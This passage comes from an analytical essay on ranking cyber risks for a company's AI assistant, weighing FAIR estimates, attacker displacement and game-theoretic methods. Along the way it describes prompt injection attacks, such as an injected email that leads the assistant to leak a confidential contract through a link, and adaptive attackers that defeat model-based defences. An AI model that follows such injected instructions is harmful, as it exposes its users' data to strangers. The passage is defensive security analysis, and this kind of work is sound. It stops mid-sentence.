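A defender of risk registers can reply that ordinary software threats change too, and that nobody should treat a register as permanent. Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, is an example. *A cyber risk economics model for organization-wide risk management (CYREM-ORM)*, by Xin, He and colleagues, attributes its 2017 data breach mainly to a failure to promptly patch a known flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. The breach exposed 147 million people's data and cost between $1.38 billion and $2 billion. Equifax's susceptibility must have jumped when attackers learned of the flaw, even though its software had not changed.

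This reply is right about the method. A FAIR analyst can enter a susceptibility of 0.0875 or a different value for each month, so the formula still works when future attack success differs from the past. But the analyst also needs a way to learn about a change before it causes a loss, which is harder than entering a new value.

If the company repeats the January test in June, it needs both the old emails and new ones from testers who are free to adapt. Resending the old emails will show whether a new model handles old attacks differently, but not how it handles attacks that criminals have invented since January.

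Small tests also detect only large changes. A rise in attack success from 0.05 to 0.5 would be obvious from 20 emails, provided that the testers had the bypass. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 would double row B's expected loss, but to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 430 test emails before the change and 430 after it.

If bypasses appear at random and each lasts a month, an annual review has a one in twelve chance of falling during a given bypass, and quarterly reviews have a one in three chance. The company can instead run a review after events such as a new model, a new filter, a new source of documents or a published attack on the same product. This is easy for changes the company makes itself. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the company should ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes, because it may not otherwise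 know about them.

Threat intelligence, meaning organised information about attackers and their methods, could provide another trigger. Xin and colleagues' CYREM-ORM, published in February 2026, feeds this information into FAIR. It uses a group's capability, motives, goals, location and preferred industries to estimate how likely the group is to attack, then looks for flaws in the company's software that the group can exploit. One of the organisations that tried it, a large British retailer, had been assessing its risks annually, and the model allowed continuous updates.

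That would suit a breach like Equifax's better than it suits row B. Catalogues of software flaws include product flaws such as EchoLeak, but they usually don't include the wording of a successful injected email, so there would be nothing to match. The model also covers only organised groups that seek out a target, so it excludes the curious employee in row A. It rates a company's vulnerability as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so row B's 0.05 would have to become 0 or 0.2, and the expected loss would be either $0 or $960,000.

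The main evidence Xin and colleagues give for the model is that users found it clearer and more timely than what they had before. They also reconstructed the Equifax breach and estimated losses within the reported range, but experts supplied some of the missing inputs, and the outcome was already known. They acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the intelligence. In their trial at a small education company, the model was not connected to security monitoring systems, which limited automatic updates.

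### Whether a fix lasts

Attacking a language model may differ from attacking ordinary software mostly in speed. People have always revised failed attacks, but in the AgentDojo tests the attacker was automated. It typically needed between 13 and 110 tries in the scenarios where it succeeded, and software can make that many in far less time than a company's quarterly review takes.

The Apache Struts patch would have closed the flaw that let attackers into Equifax. It would not have stopped attacks through other flaws, but engineers could identify the faulty code, change it and check the result. By contrast, when a vendor trains a model to refuse one injected email, nobody can list the other wordings that would have the same effect. MetaSecAlign was trained on a range of attacks, and the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

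Training models to resist attacks helps. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models resist more than 99% of the attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's contest. Better training can put an attack out of reach of most criminals for a while, which is worth paying for, but the company shouldn't enter the new rate as if it will last until the model is next replaced.

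Some fixes close off a whole class of attacks because they don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter in ordinary application code that checked the model's answers before users saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacks targeted secrets that the researchers had planted, which are probably easier for software to recognise than a confidential contract.

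Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were guaranteed to fail against them in most scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

For row B, removing links to outside addresses has the same advantage, as long as the code catches every kind of link. The company could reasonably rely on a test of that code for longer than on a test of the model. It would need to test again if someone gave the assistant another way to send data out, such as an email tool.

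## Attackers who choose their route after seeing the defences

If a new filter stops most malicious emails, the senders might give up, try another company or switch to the supplier portal. Displacement means attackers move to another route because a defence has made the first one less attractive. Displacement changes threat event frequency, which the company's analyst normally holds constant when estimating how much a control will save.

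### A filter that moves the attacks

Suppose a filter cuts row B's susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.01, as removing links did in an earlier example. If the attack frequencies stay the same, the filter also saves $192,000 a year, reducing the register's total from $320,000 to $128,000.

Assume that attackers' gains are proportional to the company's losses. Before the filter, the expected loss from a malicious email was 0.05 × $400,000, or $20,000. With the filter, it is $4,000. The expected loss from a false supplier notice (row C) is 0.30 × $50,000, or $15,000, with or without the filter. The senders of malicious emails therefore have a reason to switch to false supplier notices.

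| What the 12 email attackers do | Row A | Row B | Row C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sending emails | $50,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 | $128,000 |
| Two move to supplier uploads | $50,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| All move to supplier uploads | $50,000 | $0 | $210,000 | $260,000 |
| All go to other companies | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $80,000 |

If all 12 attacks move, row C goes from last place to first. It takes first place once more than one attack in nine moves, because one-ninth of the 12 is 4/3 attacks, which at $15,000 each raise row C's $30,000 to row A's $50,000. The filter reduces the total in every case, by between $60,000 and $240,000. At $100,000 a year, it would be worth buying if the attackers left but not if they all moved to row C.

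The assumption about gains is doubtful. Much of row B's $400,000 is the cost of investigation, claims and lost business, which the thief doesn't receive, whereas the criminal in row C receives nearly everything the company loses. If a thief could sell the leaked data for only $40,000, an email was worth $2,000 to the sender even before the filter, and a supplier upload would already have been more attractive. The senders presumably use email because they have no supplier login.

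Attackers could more easily keep using email but give a false bank account, which requires no login and leaves no instruction for the filter to find. The company's register still doesn't include this attack, so the losses would not appear in row B or row C.

### The argument from terrorism risk analysis

Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem since the US government began ranking terrorist threats with a formula much like FAIR's. The government's formula calculates risk as threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability times consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works, found that the field mostly defines terrorism risk by these three factors.

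Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among the factors and can't show how best to divide a budget. He also warned against assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how they pursue their goals. The argument against a fixed likelihood runs as follows:

1. A ranking by threat, vulnerability and consequence is a sound guide to spending only if the threat figure still holds after the defender has spent the money.
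2. Intelligent attackers compare their options and choose the one that best serves their aims.
3. Defences change the value of those options, and attackers can often observe or test the defences.
4. The probability of each attack therefore depends on which defence the defender chooses and on what the attackers have learned.
5. A ranking that holds the threat figure fixed can therefore direct money to the wrong defence.

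The US National Research Council made this criticism in its 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of that review, explains that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on the consequences of the attack. But a terrorist who wants mass casualties would choose an attack that is likely to cause them. The review committee recommended against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected its faults, which also included needless complexity.

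Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed that what attackers learn can change the best defence. In their example, an attacker can strike one of two targets, East or West, which could be ports. An attack on East has a 30% chance of success, and an attack on West has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. Defending one target heavily would cut the deaths there to 100,000, while defending both lightly would cut them to 200,000 at either.

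An attacker with no further information chooses West. Defending West heavily then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for defending both ports lightly. But suppose the defender's estimates stay the same and the attacker can find out beforehand whether the West attack would work. In the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, the attacker turns to East. Defending both ports lightly now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives on average, more than the 540,000 from defending West alone.

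The same could happen in row B if a criminal tests the email on the same assistant, finds that it fails, and sends a false invoice instead.

Past success rates can also be misleading when attackers switch methods in response to the defences. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, one type of attack succeeded 46% of the time and another only 11%, so the defender strengthens defences against the first. But skilled attackers had mostly used the first type and unskilled attackers the second. Each group was about twice as likely to succeed with the second type, so attackers pushed towards it would succeed more often.

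The example is somewhat contrived. The skilled attackers chose the type that worked less well for them in 1,000 of 1,011 attacks, and their 91% success rate with the other type comes from only 11 attempts. Still, the same kind of mixture could affect row C, where the 0.30 applies to people who already know what a supplier's invoices look like. Email senders who moved there might succeed half as often. If all 12 moved, the company's total would be $170,000 instead of $260,000, and row C would still rank first.

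### Whether the criticism is fair

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, had defended the approach that Brown and Cox criticised. As Brown and Cox quote them, they called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They also saw no fundamental difference between basing probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and for natural hazards.

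Ezell later replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' methods would work at a realistic scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

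Brown and Cox are right that the formula can fail, but a counterexample doesn't show how often it does, which matters to a company with one risk analyst. They write that "better risk analysis is easy", but Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), who favour one of the alternatives, say in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that all the methods they compare for predicting an opponent take significant effort.

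The third step of the argument is also weaker for a company than for a government. Opportunists who send the same email everywhere never look at any one company's defences. The Open Group distinguishes attackers who seek out a specific target from those who come across one by chance, and only those seeking a specific target are likely to study the supplier portal. If half of row B's attackers never considered another route and the other six moved, the total would be $194,000. Row C would still rank first, at $120,000, so the criticism holds even if only some attackers choose their route after seeing the defences.

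### Why a one-pass estimate misses the response

FAIR accounts for attackers' responses to defences through the probability of action, which should fall if a filter makes an attack seem less rewarding, harder or riskier. But the FAIR Institute also lets analysts skip this factor and estimate threat event frequency directly. An analyst in a hurry will probably do so, and the estimate will then depend on which defences the analyst had in mind.

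Analysts using SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rate an attacker's capability, intent and targeting (how far the attacker singles out a particular organisation). *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira et al., 2019) lists it among methods that, with few exceptions, don't explicitly consider whether threats are intentional. That seems too harsh on SP 800-30, since analysts using it do rate intent.

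In both methods, though, the analyst can describe the attackers once, rank the rows, choose a control and then lower the susceptibility of the row it protects. A filter bought by the head of IT security would lower row B's susceptibility. The finance director, who owns row C, may have no reason to revise its frequency, or may not know about the filter.

Repeating the estimate every year doesn't solve the problem. Suppose phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details would cut row C's susceptibility from 0.30 to 0.03, and the company can afford either the calls or the filter. It buys the filter, and all 12 attackers move to row C. The next register shows 14 attacks on row C and none on row B, so the filter seems useless. Replacing it with the calls appears to reduce the total from $260,000 to $71,000. But once the filter is gone, the attackers return to email and the total rises to $293,000.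 The company could keep switching between the two controls indefinitely.

To avoid this, the company has to predict the attackers' response to each option before choosing one:

| Controls | Value to attackers: email, supplier upload | Total with fixed frequencies | Total if all 12 take the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 15 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Filter | 4, 15 | $128,000 | $260,000 |
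| Telephone calls | 20, 1.5 | $293,000 | $293,000 |
| Both | 4, 1.5 | $101,000 | $101,000 |

If attack frequencies are fixed, the telephone calls save $27,000 with or without the filter. If attackers respond to the defences, the calls save $159,000 once the filter is in place, because they close the route attackers would otherwise switch to. Two controls on different routes can therefore be worth much more together than separately, whereas the savings from two controls on the same route overlap.

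This is a small version of the two-level optimisation that Cox recommends, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses a defence. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood's appendix to the 2008 review, adds a third stage in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. The National Academies explain that this model produces attack probabilities, so experts don't have to supply them. The committee calls it "very conservative" because the defender prepares for the worst possible attacks.

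### Adversarial risk analysis, step by step

The table assumes that the company knows exactly what each route is worth to attackers. Adversarial risk analysis replaces that knowledge with probabilities. The company could apply it to the filter in four steps:

1. **Model the attacker's choice.** For each defence *d* and route *a*, the analyst writes down the attacker's expected gain, *G*(*d*, *a*). With the filter, an email is worth 4 units. A supplier upload is worth 15 − *K*, where *K* is the cost of getting a supplier login.
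2. **Put uncertainty on the unknowns.** The analyst has little idea what a login costs, and treats every value of *K* from 0 to 20 units as equally likely.
3. **Calculate the attack probabilities.** The probability of route *a* under defence *d*, written *p*(*a* | *d*), is the probability that *a* gives the highest gain. Attackers prefer the upload when 15 − *K* is greater than 4, so when *K* is below 11, which has a probability of 11/20 or 0.55.
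4. **Choose the defence.** The analyst repeats the calculation for every defence and picks the one with the lowest expected loss, including its own cost.

With the filter alone, 6.6 of the 12 attacks should move on average. Row B then has 5.4 attacks a year and row C has 8.6, and the total loss is about $201,000 a year. The filter saves about $119,000 a year, roughly halfway between the savings when no attacks move and when all of them do.

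The list of routes in the first step matters most, because the analysis can't predict a move to a route that isn't on it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) shows how to draw up such a list as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the paths to it below, including both prompt injection and conventional break-ins. For a criminal who wants a payment, the tree should include the email with a false bank account.

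Attackers also differ in how they decide, and Banks and colleagues let the analyst combine several types of attacker. If half of the senders never consider another route, the expected number of moves falls to 3.3 and the total to about $164,000.

Rios Insua and colleagues applied the method to a document management company with 60 staff. A competitor considers disrupting its website with up to 30 distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. The competitor gains customers while the site is down, pays €792 for each attack, and risks an average penalty of €2.43 million if caught. The researchers simulated this choice 1,000 times for each level of protection, drawing different values for what they didn't know about the competitor. The averages below follow from their published probabilities:

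| Traffic the protection can absorb (gigabits a second) | Cost | Chance of any attack | Average number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 2 | €2,400 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 5 | €3,600 | 100% | 26.6 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 100% | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | 0% | 0 |

In this model, attack frequency doesn't fall in proportion to susceptibility. Under the researchers' assumptions, only about 3% of attacks would get through the €4,800 protection, yet the competitor still launches three-quarters as many as before. The most expensive option stops the attacks entirely and is part of the best set of controls.

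The result depends heavily on the assumptions about the competitor. Against the €4,800 protection, an attack would bring in about €1,200 on average and cost about €5,700 in fees and expected penalties. The competitor presumably attacks anyway because Rios Insua and colleagues assume it likes taking risks. A much cheaper level of protection might deter a more cautious attacker. The competitor also has only one method of attack, so the case shows deterrence but can't show whether an attacker would switch to another route.

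### Compared with a game-theoretic equilibrium

Game theory solves for the company's and the attacker's choices together. In a Nash equilibrium, neither could do better by changing only its own choice. When the attacker sees the defence first, the company uses the two-level calculation in the table of controls, which requires it to know the attacker's aims and estimates exactly.

Small errors in that knowledge can have large effects. If the analyst set the cost of a supplier login at 10 units, the middle of the range, an upload would be worth 5 units to an attacker and an email 4, so all 12 attackers would switch to uploads and the total would be $260,000. At 12 units, an upload would be worth 3, so nobody would switch and the total would be $128,000. Adversarial risk analysis avoids this jump by averaging over the range.

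A Bayesian game also allows for uncertainty by giving the attacker several possible types, each with a probability. It assumes that both sides share those probabilities, which is unrealistic for a company and a criminal. Yet Banks and colleagues prove that Bayesian games and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same defence when the attacker sees it before acting. The practical difference is that adversarial risk analysis gives the company a way to build the probabilities from its own beliefs.

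The methods can disagree when the attacker can't see the defence, because the company must then estimate what the attacker believes about it. Suppose an attacker could get a supplier login for free and thinks there is a probability *q* that the company has the filter. Sending an email is then worth 20 − 16*q* units, so the supplier route looks better once *q* exceeds 5/16, or about 31%. A rumour about the filter could therefore shift attacks to the supplier route even if the company had never bought the filter.

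| Method | What the company must supply about attackers | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass FAIR estimate | Number of attacks in each row | Expected loss with that number fixed |
| Nash equilibrium, defence visible | Exact aims and estimates of success | Best defence against an attacker who always chooses best |
| Bayesian game | Possible types, with probabilities both sides share | Best defence averaged over the types |
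| Adversarial risk analysis | Its own probabilities for attackers' aims, beliefs and ways of deciding | Attack probabilities for each defence, then the best defence |
| Robust optimisation | A set of attack probabilities it can't rule out | Defence with the smallest worst-case loss |

Brown and Cox prefer the last of these because they doubt that a defender can put reliable probabilities on what an attacker knows. If the company can afford only one control, the worst total in the examples is $260,000 with the filter and $293,000 with the telephone calls. If the two controls cost about the same, the company could therefore choose the filter without estimating how many attackers will change route.

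### Evidence that attackers move

The case for displacement rests more on reasoning and examples than on measurement. The National Academies cite research on terrorists who turn to less protected targets, and say that protection can also change the method of attack, for example from hijacking planes to bombing them. They also describe the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, in which the bomb entered the system in Malta, where security was minimal, and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection. The attackers found a weak link, but this example doesn't show that stronger security elsewhere pushed them to it.

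Rios Insua and colleagues say, without giving figures, that attackers usually give up once a company has blocked a denial-of-service attack, and then try another target or method. If the email senders did the same, the company would benefit whenever they chose another target. A method described in CREATE's *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism* counts this deterrence benefit separately from reduced vulnerability. If all 12 attackers left, $192,000 of the filter's saving would come from lower susceptibility and $48,000 from deterrence.

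There is even less evidence about RAG systems. The searches for injected instructions on the web and in email can't show displacement, because they don't compare the attacks on a company before and after it added a defence.

Displacement from row B may also be smaller than the example suggests, because the senders could hardly detect the filter from their failures. All 12 emails would fail in 54% of years without it and 89% with it. The senders would be more likely to learn about the filter from its vendor's advertising.

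The company has some control over what attackers learn. It would gain by telling suppliers that it confirms every change of bank details by telephone, since this makes row C less attractive. Publicising the filter is a harder decision, because it would help if the senders moved on to other companies but hurt if they switched to false invoices.

The company can also check for displacement by counting false notices in row C after it installs the filter, but the counts will be small. Row C would rank first at about 3.3 attacks a year. If no attackers had switched to row C and the average were still two a year, there would be a 14% chance of four or more in a year, so one bad year wouldn't show whether the filter had caused any to switch.

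## How reliable a ranking from uncertain estimates is

The company's order of B, A, C depends on attack counts, success rates and costs that could each be several times too high or too low. A ranking is reliable if replacing every estimate with its true value would leave the rows in the same order, even if the estimates are poor. If row B truly costs $2 million a year and row A $300,000, the register's estimates for both are far too low, but it still ranks them correctly.

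### Rows A and B within a factor of ten

Suppose the analyst treats $240,000 for row B and $50,000 for row A as medians, so each true expected loss is as likely to be above the figure as below it. Suppose also that the analyst is 90% confident that each true value lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. The range is then $24,000 to $2.4 million a year for row B and $5,000 to $500,000 for row A. These ranges are wide, but in earlier examples, changing the source of just one input moved row B's estimate as low as $37,000 and as high as $4.6 million.

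If both losses follow log-normal distributions, their logarithms follow normal distributions. About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so each logarithm has a standard deviation of σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40. The probability that row B truly exceeds row A is

Φ( ln(240,000 / 50,000) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two logarithms, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the probability is about 0.79, so the analyst would put the wrong row first about one time in five, even though one estimate is almost five times the other.

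The rest of the order is less certain. With the same ranges and independent errors, row B has an 85% chance of exceeding row C, but row A has only a 60% chance. The chance that the correct order is B, A, C, from highest to lowest, is 42%. A ranking by the chance of a very bad year would be even less certain, because it also depends on whether one bypass could cause several leaks.

To be 95% sure that row B exceeds row A, the analyst would have to narrow both ranges to between a third of the median and three times the median. The chat logs might make that possible for row A, but it would be hard for row B because nobody has a good count of attacks.

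### Errors that cancel

Rows A and B both depend on how often the model follows instructions it should ignore. If the company has never tested this, and the model follows them twice as often as the analyst assumed, the true figures are $100,000 for row A and $480,000 for row B. Both estimates were too low by the same factor, so row B is still 4.8 times row A.

A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half of the variance in each logarithm came from a shared source like this. The shared part cancels out when the analyst compares the two rows, and the probability that row B exceeds row A rises from 0.79 to 0.87. The 0.5 is a guess, because a model that resists instructions in emails can still follow them when an employee types them.

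The error cancels only when the rows being compared share it. Row C involves no instruction, so an analyst who hasn't tested the model could rank rows B and C in the wrong order. The error also doesn't cancel when the company compares a saving with a price. A control that saves $192,000 a year is worth buying at $150,000, but if row B is half as large as the analyst thought, the control saves only $96,000.

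Errors can also go in opposite directions. If attackers move from email to the supplier portal, the analyst will overestimate row B and underestimate row C. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5, the probability that row B exceeds row C falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

The people making the estimates are another source of shared error. Each of the three rows has a different owner, and if the owners estimate their own rows, a cautious finance director could push row C above row A even if the two risks were equal. Having the same group estimate all three rows would be better, because a habit of guessing high would then affect them all.

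### Whether security experts are calibrated

An analyst is calibrated if 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. If this analyst's ranges contained it only half the time, the real uncertainty would be much larger, and the probability that row B exceeds row A would be 0.63 instead of 0.79.

Some overconfidence is likely. The most direct evidence comes from *Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023), which surveyed practitioners in physical security and cybersecurity. The survey asked how often they knew the likelihood of a risk and how often they felt confident in their assessments, and it found clear signs of overconfidence. However, it compared practitioners' confidence with the information they had, not with later events, so it doesn't show how often a 90% range would miss the true value.

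De Wit and colleagues also found signs of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. This is a problem for risk registers because analysts need detailed scenarios. "A stranger's email makes the assistant leak a contract through a link" may seem more likely than "someone outside obtains a contract", although it can't be. An analyst who describes row B in a paragraph and row C in five words may overrate row B solely because of the extra detail.

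A single forecast of 15% can't be verified, because it can be right whether or not the event happens. Predictions about security risks have been called "non-verifiable by nature" for this reason, but that is too pessimistic about forecasters, who can be checked over many forecasts. If someone makes 100 forecasts of 15%, about 15 of the events should happen, even if the events have little in common. In practice, a company that ranks three risks would take decades to collect 100 yearly forecasts.

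*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) cites research showing that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they receive consistent, detailed feedback on their errors. The analyst gets almost no feedback on row B, because most years have no leaks. The analyst could practise by estimating quantities that can be checked every month, such as the number of injected emails in quarantine or the number of suppliers changing their bank details.

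It is less clear that calibration training works. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites several studies of it, including one that, according to its title, found that feedback from a scoring rule did not improve calibration. No published study appears to test whether training improves security experts' loss estimates. The Open Group's exercise with two bets takes little time and may prompt an analyst to widen a range, but a company shouldn't assume that its analysts are calibrated just because they have done it.

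A company can instead test its experts before relying on them. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a system that does this with Roger Cooke's method. Experts give a median and a range for quantities whose true values the researchers can look up, such as the number of new types of ransomware in the past year. The researchers use these answers to decide how much weight to give each expert when combining their estimates. This is sensible if the test questions resemble the real ones, but an expert on ransomware may know little about false supplier notices.

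Language models can do well on a narrower task. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a test in which panels of simulated experts predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panels saw the other results and estimated the missing one. Their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 or higher and were off by about five percentage points on average. An error of that size is small for a rate near 50%, but row B's susceptibility is only 5%, so the same error could double it or reduce it to zero. The panels also had results for similar agents, whereas the company has no loss data from comparable companies.

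### Whether FAIR forecasts have come true

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of FAIR forecasts with the losses that followed. FAIR Institute's *How to Assess Quality in Cyber Risk Forecasting* does explain how a company can compare its forecasts with its incidents and adjust the forecasts. In its example, the company had overestimated attacks by cybercriminals and underestimated attacks by insiders. Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate* argues that FAIR has no built-in way to keep testing estimates against actual events. Resilience sells a competing product, but the criticism seems reasonable, since a company can follow every step of FAIR without ever checking its past estimates.

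Two companies have run similar tests on other models. Cyentia's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes fitting a model to data ending in June 2021, 2022 or 2023 and comparing its forecasts with the following year's incident rates. The true rates fell within the model's ranges each time. However, the model missed a steep rise that began in June 2022, and prompt injection attacks could rise just as suddenly.

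Safe Security, which supplies analysis for the FAIR Institute's website on breach costs, tested its own cost model on eight ransomware attacks. The costs ranged from $650,000 to $209 million, and all eight fell within the model's predicted ranges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds:

- Safe Security didn't know which controls the victims had, so each range ran from the cost with every control in place to the cost with none.
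- It counted lost revenue as a loss, although a company that makes fewer sales usually also has lower expenses.
- For the manufacturer Benchmark Electronics, it took $37.5 million as the lost revenue because that was the middle of a projection from $15 million to $60 million.

The test also covered only the cost of attacks that had happened, so it says nothing about how often to expect one.

The closest thing to a check on a FAIR input comes from the FAIR Institute's *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia’s Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)*, which reports that a flat rate of $150 per record routinely produces estimates $10 million above the actual losses. The institute's later post on AI agents used the same rate to reach its $75 million figure.

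How a company groups its risks can also affect its forecasts. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) compares common classifications by how well they forecast losses that were not in the original data. Classifications designed for business use appear too restrictive, while those based on impact, or that change over time, seem to do better. This gives some support for defining each row by the loss a risk leads to instead of by a label such as "prompt injection".

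### Choosing controls without settling the order

A company ranks threats to decide what to do about them, but it can sometimes decide without knowing the order. Suppose that removing links to outside addresses costs $10,000 a year and cuts row B's expected loss by 80%, as in the earlier example. The control pays for itself if row B's expected loss is more than $12,500 a year. With the analyst's wide range for row B, the probability of that is 98%, although the probability that row B's expected loss exceeds row A's is only 79%.

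Limiting each search to files the user may open is an even easier choice. It removes row A entirely and cuts row B by about two-thirds, so it reduces whichever of the two is larger. Confirming new bank details by telephone would cut row C by 90% and take only a few calls a year. If all three controls are this cheap, the company should adopt all three, whichever of the six possible orders of the rows is correct.

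The order of the controls matters more when they are expensive or the company can afford only one, but ranking them may be no easier then. Limiting searches would save $212,000 a year across rows A and B, and removing links would save $192,000. Limiting searches is the better choice only if row B is less than eight times as large as row A, which has a probability of 0.60 under the analyst's ranges. Moulton and colleagues compared controls and found a much wider gap between access control and redaction, but a real company's gap may be narrower.

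### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule for AI agents tells developers which combinations of abilities to avoid without asking them to estimate any probabilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

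Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a malicious message, gathers private emails and forwards them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by accepting email only from trusted senders, keeping private data out of the assistant's reach, or requiring a person to approve messages to new recipients. Any one of these stops the attack, even if the model follows the malicious instructions, because the attack needs untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to send messages without approval.

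The company's assistant has all three: it reads inbound email and supplier files, it can search confidential documents, and its links can send data out through a user's browser. Removing the links would make it comply with the rule. Meta suggests a similar control for a travel assistant, which would be allowed to open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it builds itself.

The FAIR Institute claims that keeping to two properties "mathematically removes entire loss paths" from a risk analysis. That is right for row B if the control works perfectly, because without a way out for the data there is no leak. It doesn't hold for every row:

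| Property the company removes | Row A: employee | Row B: email | Row C: supplier document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs: no email or supplier files in the corpus | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Sensitive data: no restricted files within reach | Removed | Little left to steal | Remains |
| Outside communication: no links in answers | Remains | Removed | Remains |

In row C, the clerk provides the missing property by sending the money through the bank. The attack doesn't require the assistant to use a link or a confidential file, so two of the three ways of following the rule leave the expected loss at $30,000. Only removing supplier files from the corpus blocks the attack, and the clerk would then have to look up bank details elsewhere.

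Meta says that the rule isn't sufficient protection against misinformation in an agent's answers. It lists such misinformation among the less serious results of prompt injection, but a false answer could lead a company to pay a criminal $50,000. Meta also warns that users may approve a request without reading it. The clerk in row C could read everything carefully and still approve the payment, because the false notice looks genuine. Human approval helps here only if the person checks a second source, such as the telephone number already on file.

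The FAIR Institute assigns a susceptibility of nearly 1.0 to unchecked agents that break the rule, which is also too simple. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the best attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in only 13% of scenarios within 150 tries. A serious leak is possible when an agent has all three properties, but its probability still depends on the model and the attacker.

### The NCSC's advice on prompt injection

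The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises companies to limit what a model can do if prompt injection succeeds. David C, its technical director for platforms research, published the advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent it by telling the database which parts of a query are data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it.

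David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. His advice to developers and risk owners is to:

- treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove
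- put limits on the system's actions in ordinary software, outside the model
- distrust lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction
- log inputs, outputs and failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not have a good use for a language model.

He also endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the company's assistant couldn't search board papers while a stranger's email was in its prompt, so the attack in row B would fail. The rule would do little against the attack in row C, because a supplier is entitled to tell a customer about a new bank account and the clerk has the authority to pay.

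Row B should therefore stay on the risk register after the company buys a filter. David C gives no attack frequencies or costs, so his advice can't help rank the row.

The NCSC doesn't appear to have revised the December post, but it has since issued broader advice on AI agents. In May, it and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC published further advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions. This interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, told organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, to give agents access only to what a task requires, and to block network connections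 by default where possible. For the company's assistant, these recommendations again support narrower searches and no outside links.

### Severity scores for flaws

Security teams may already have a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score for prompt injection. EchoLeak, for example, scored 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects factors such as the access an attacker needs and how much damage a successful attack does to the system. It doesn't include what an attack would cost a particular company, so EchoLeak's score was the same for a company with no secrets in its mailboxes as for a law firm.

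OWASP has extended CVSS to AI agents in a system called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

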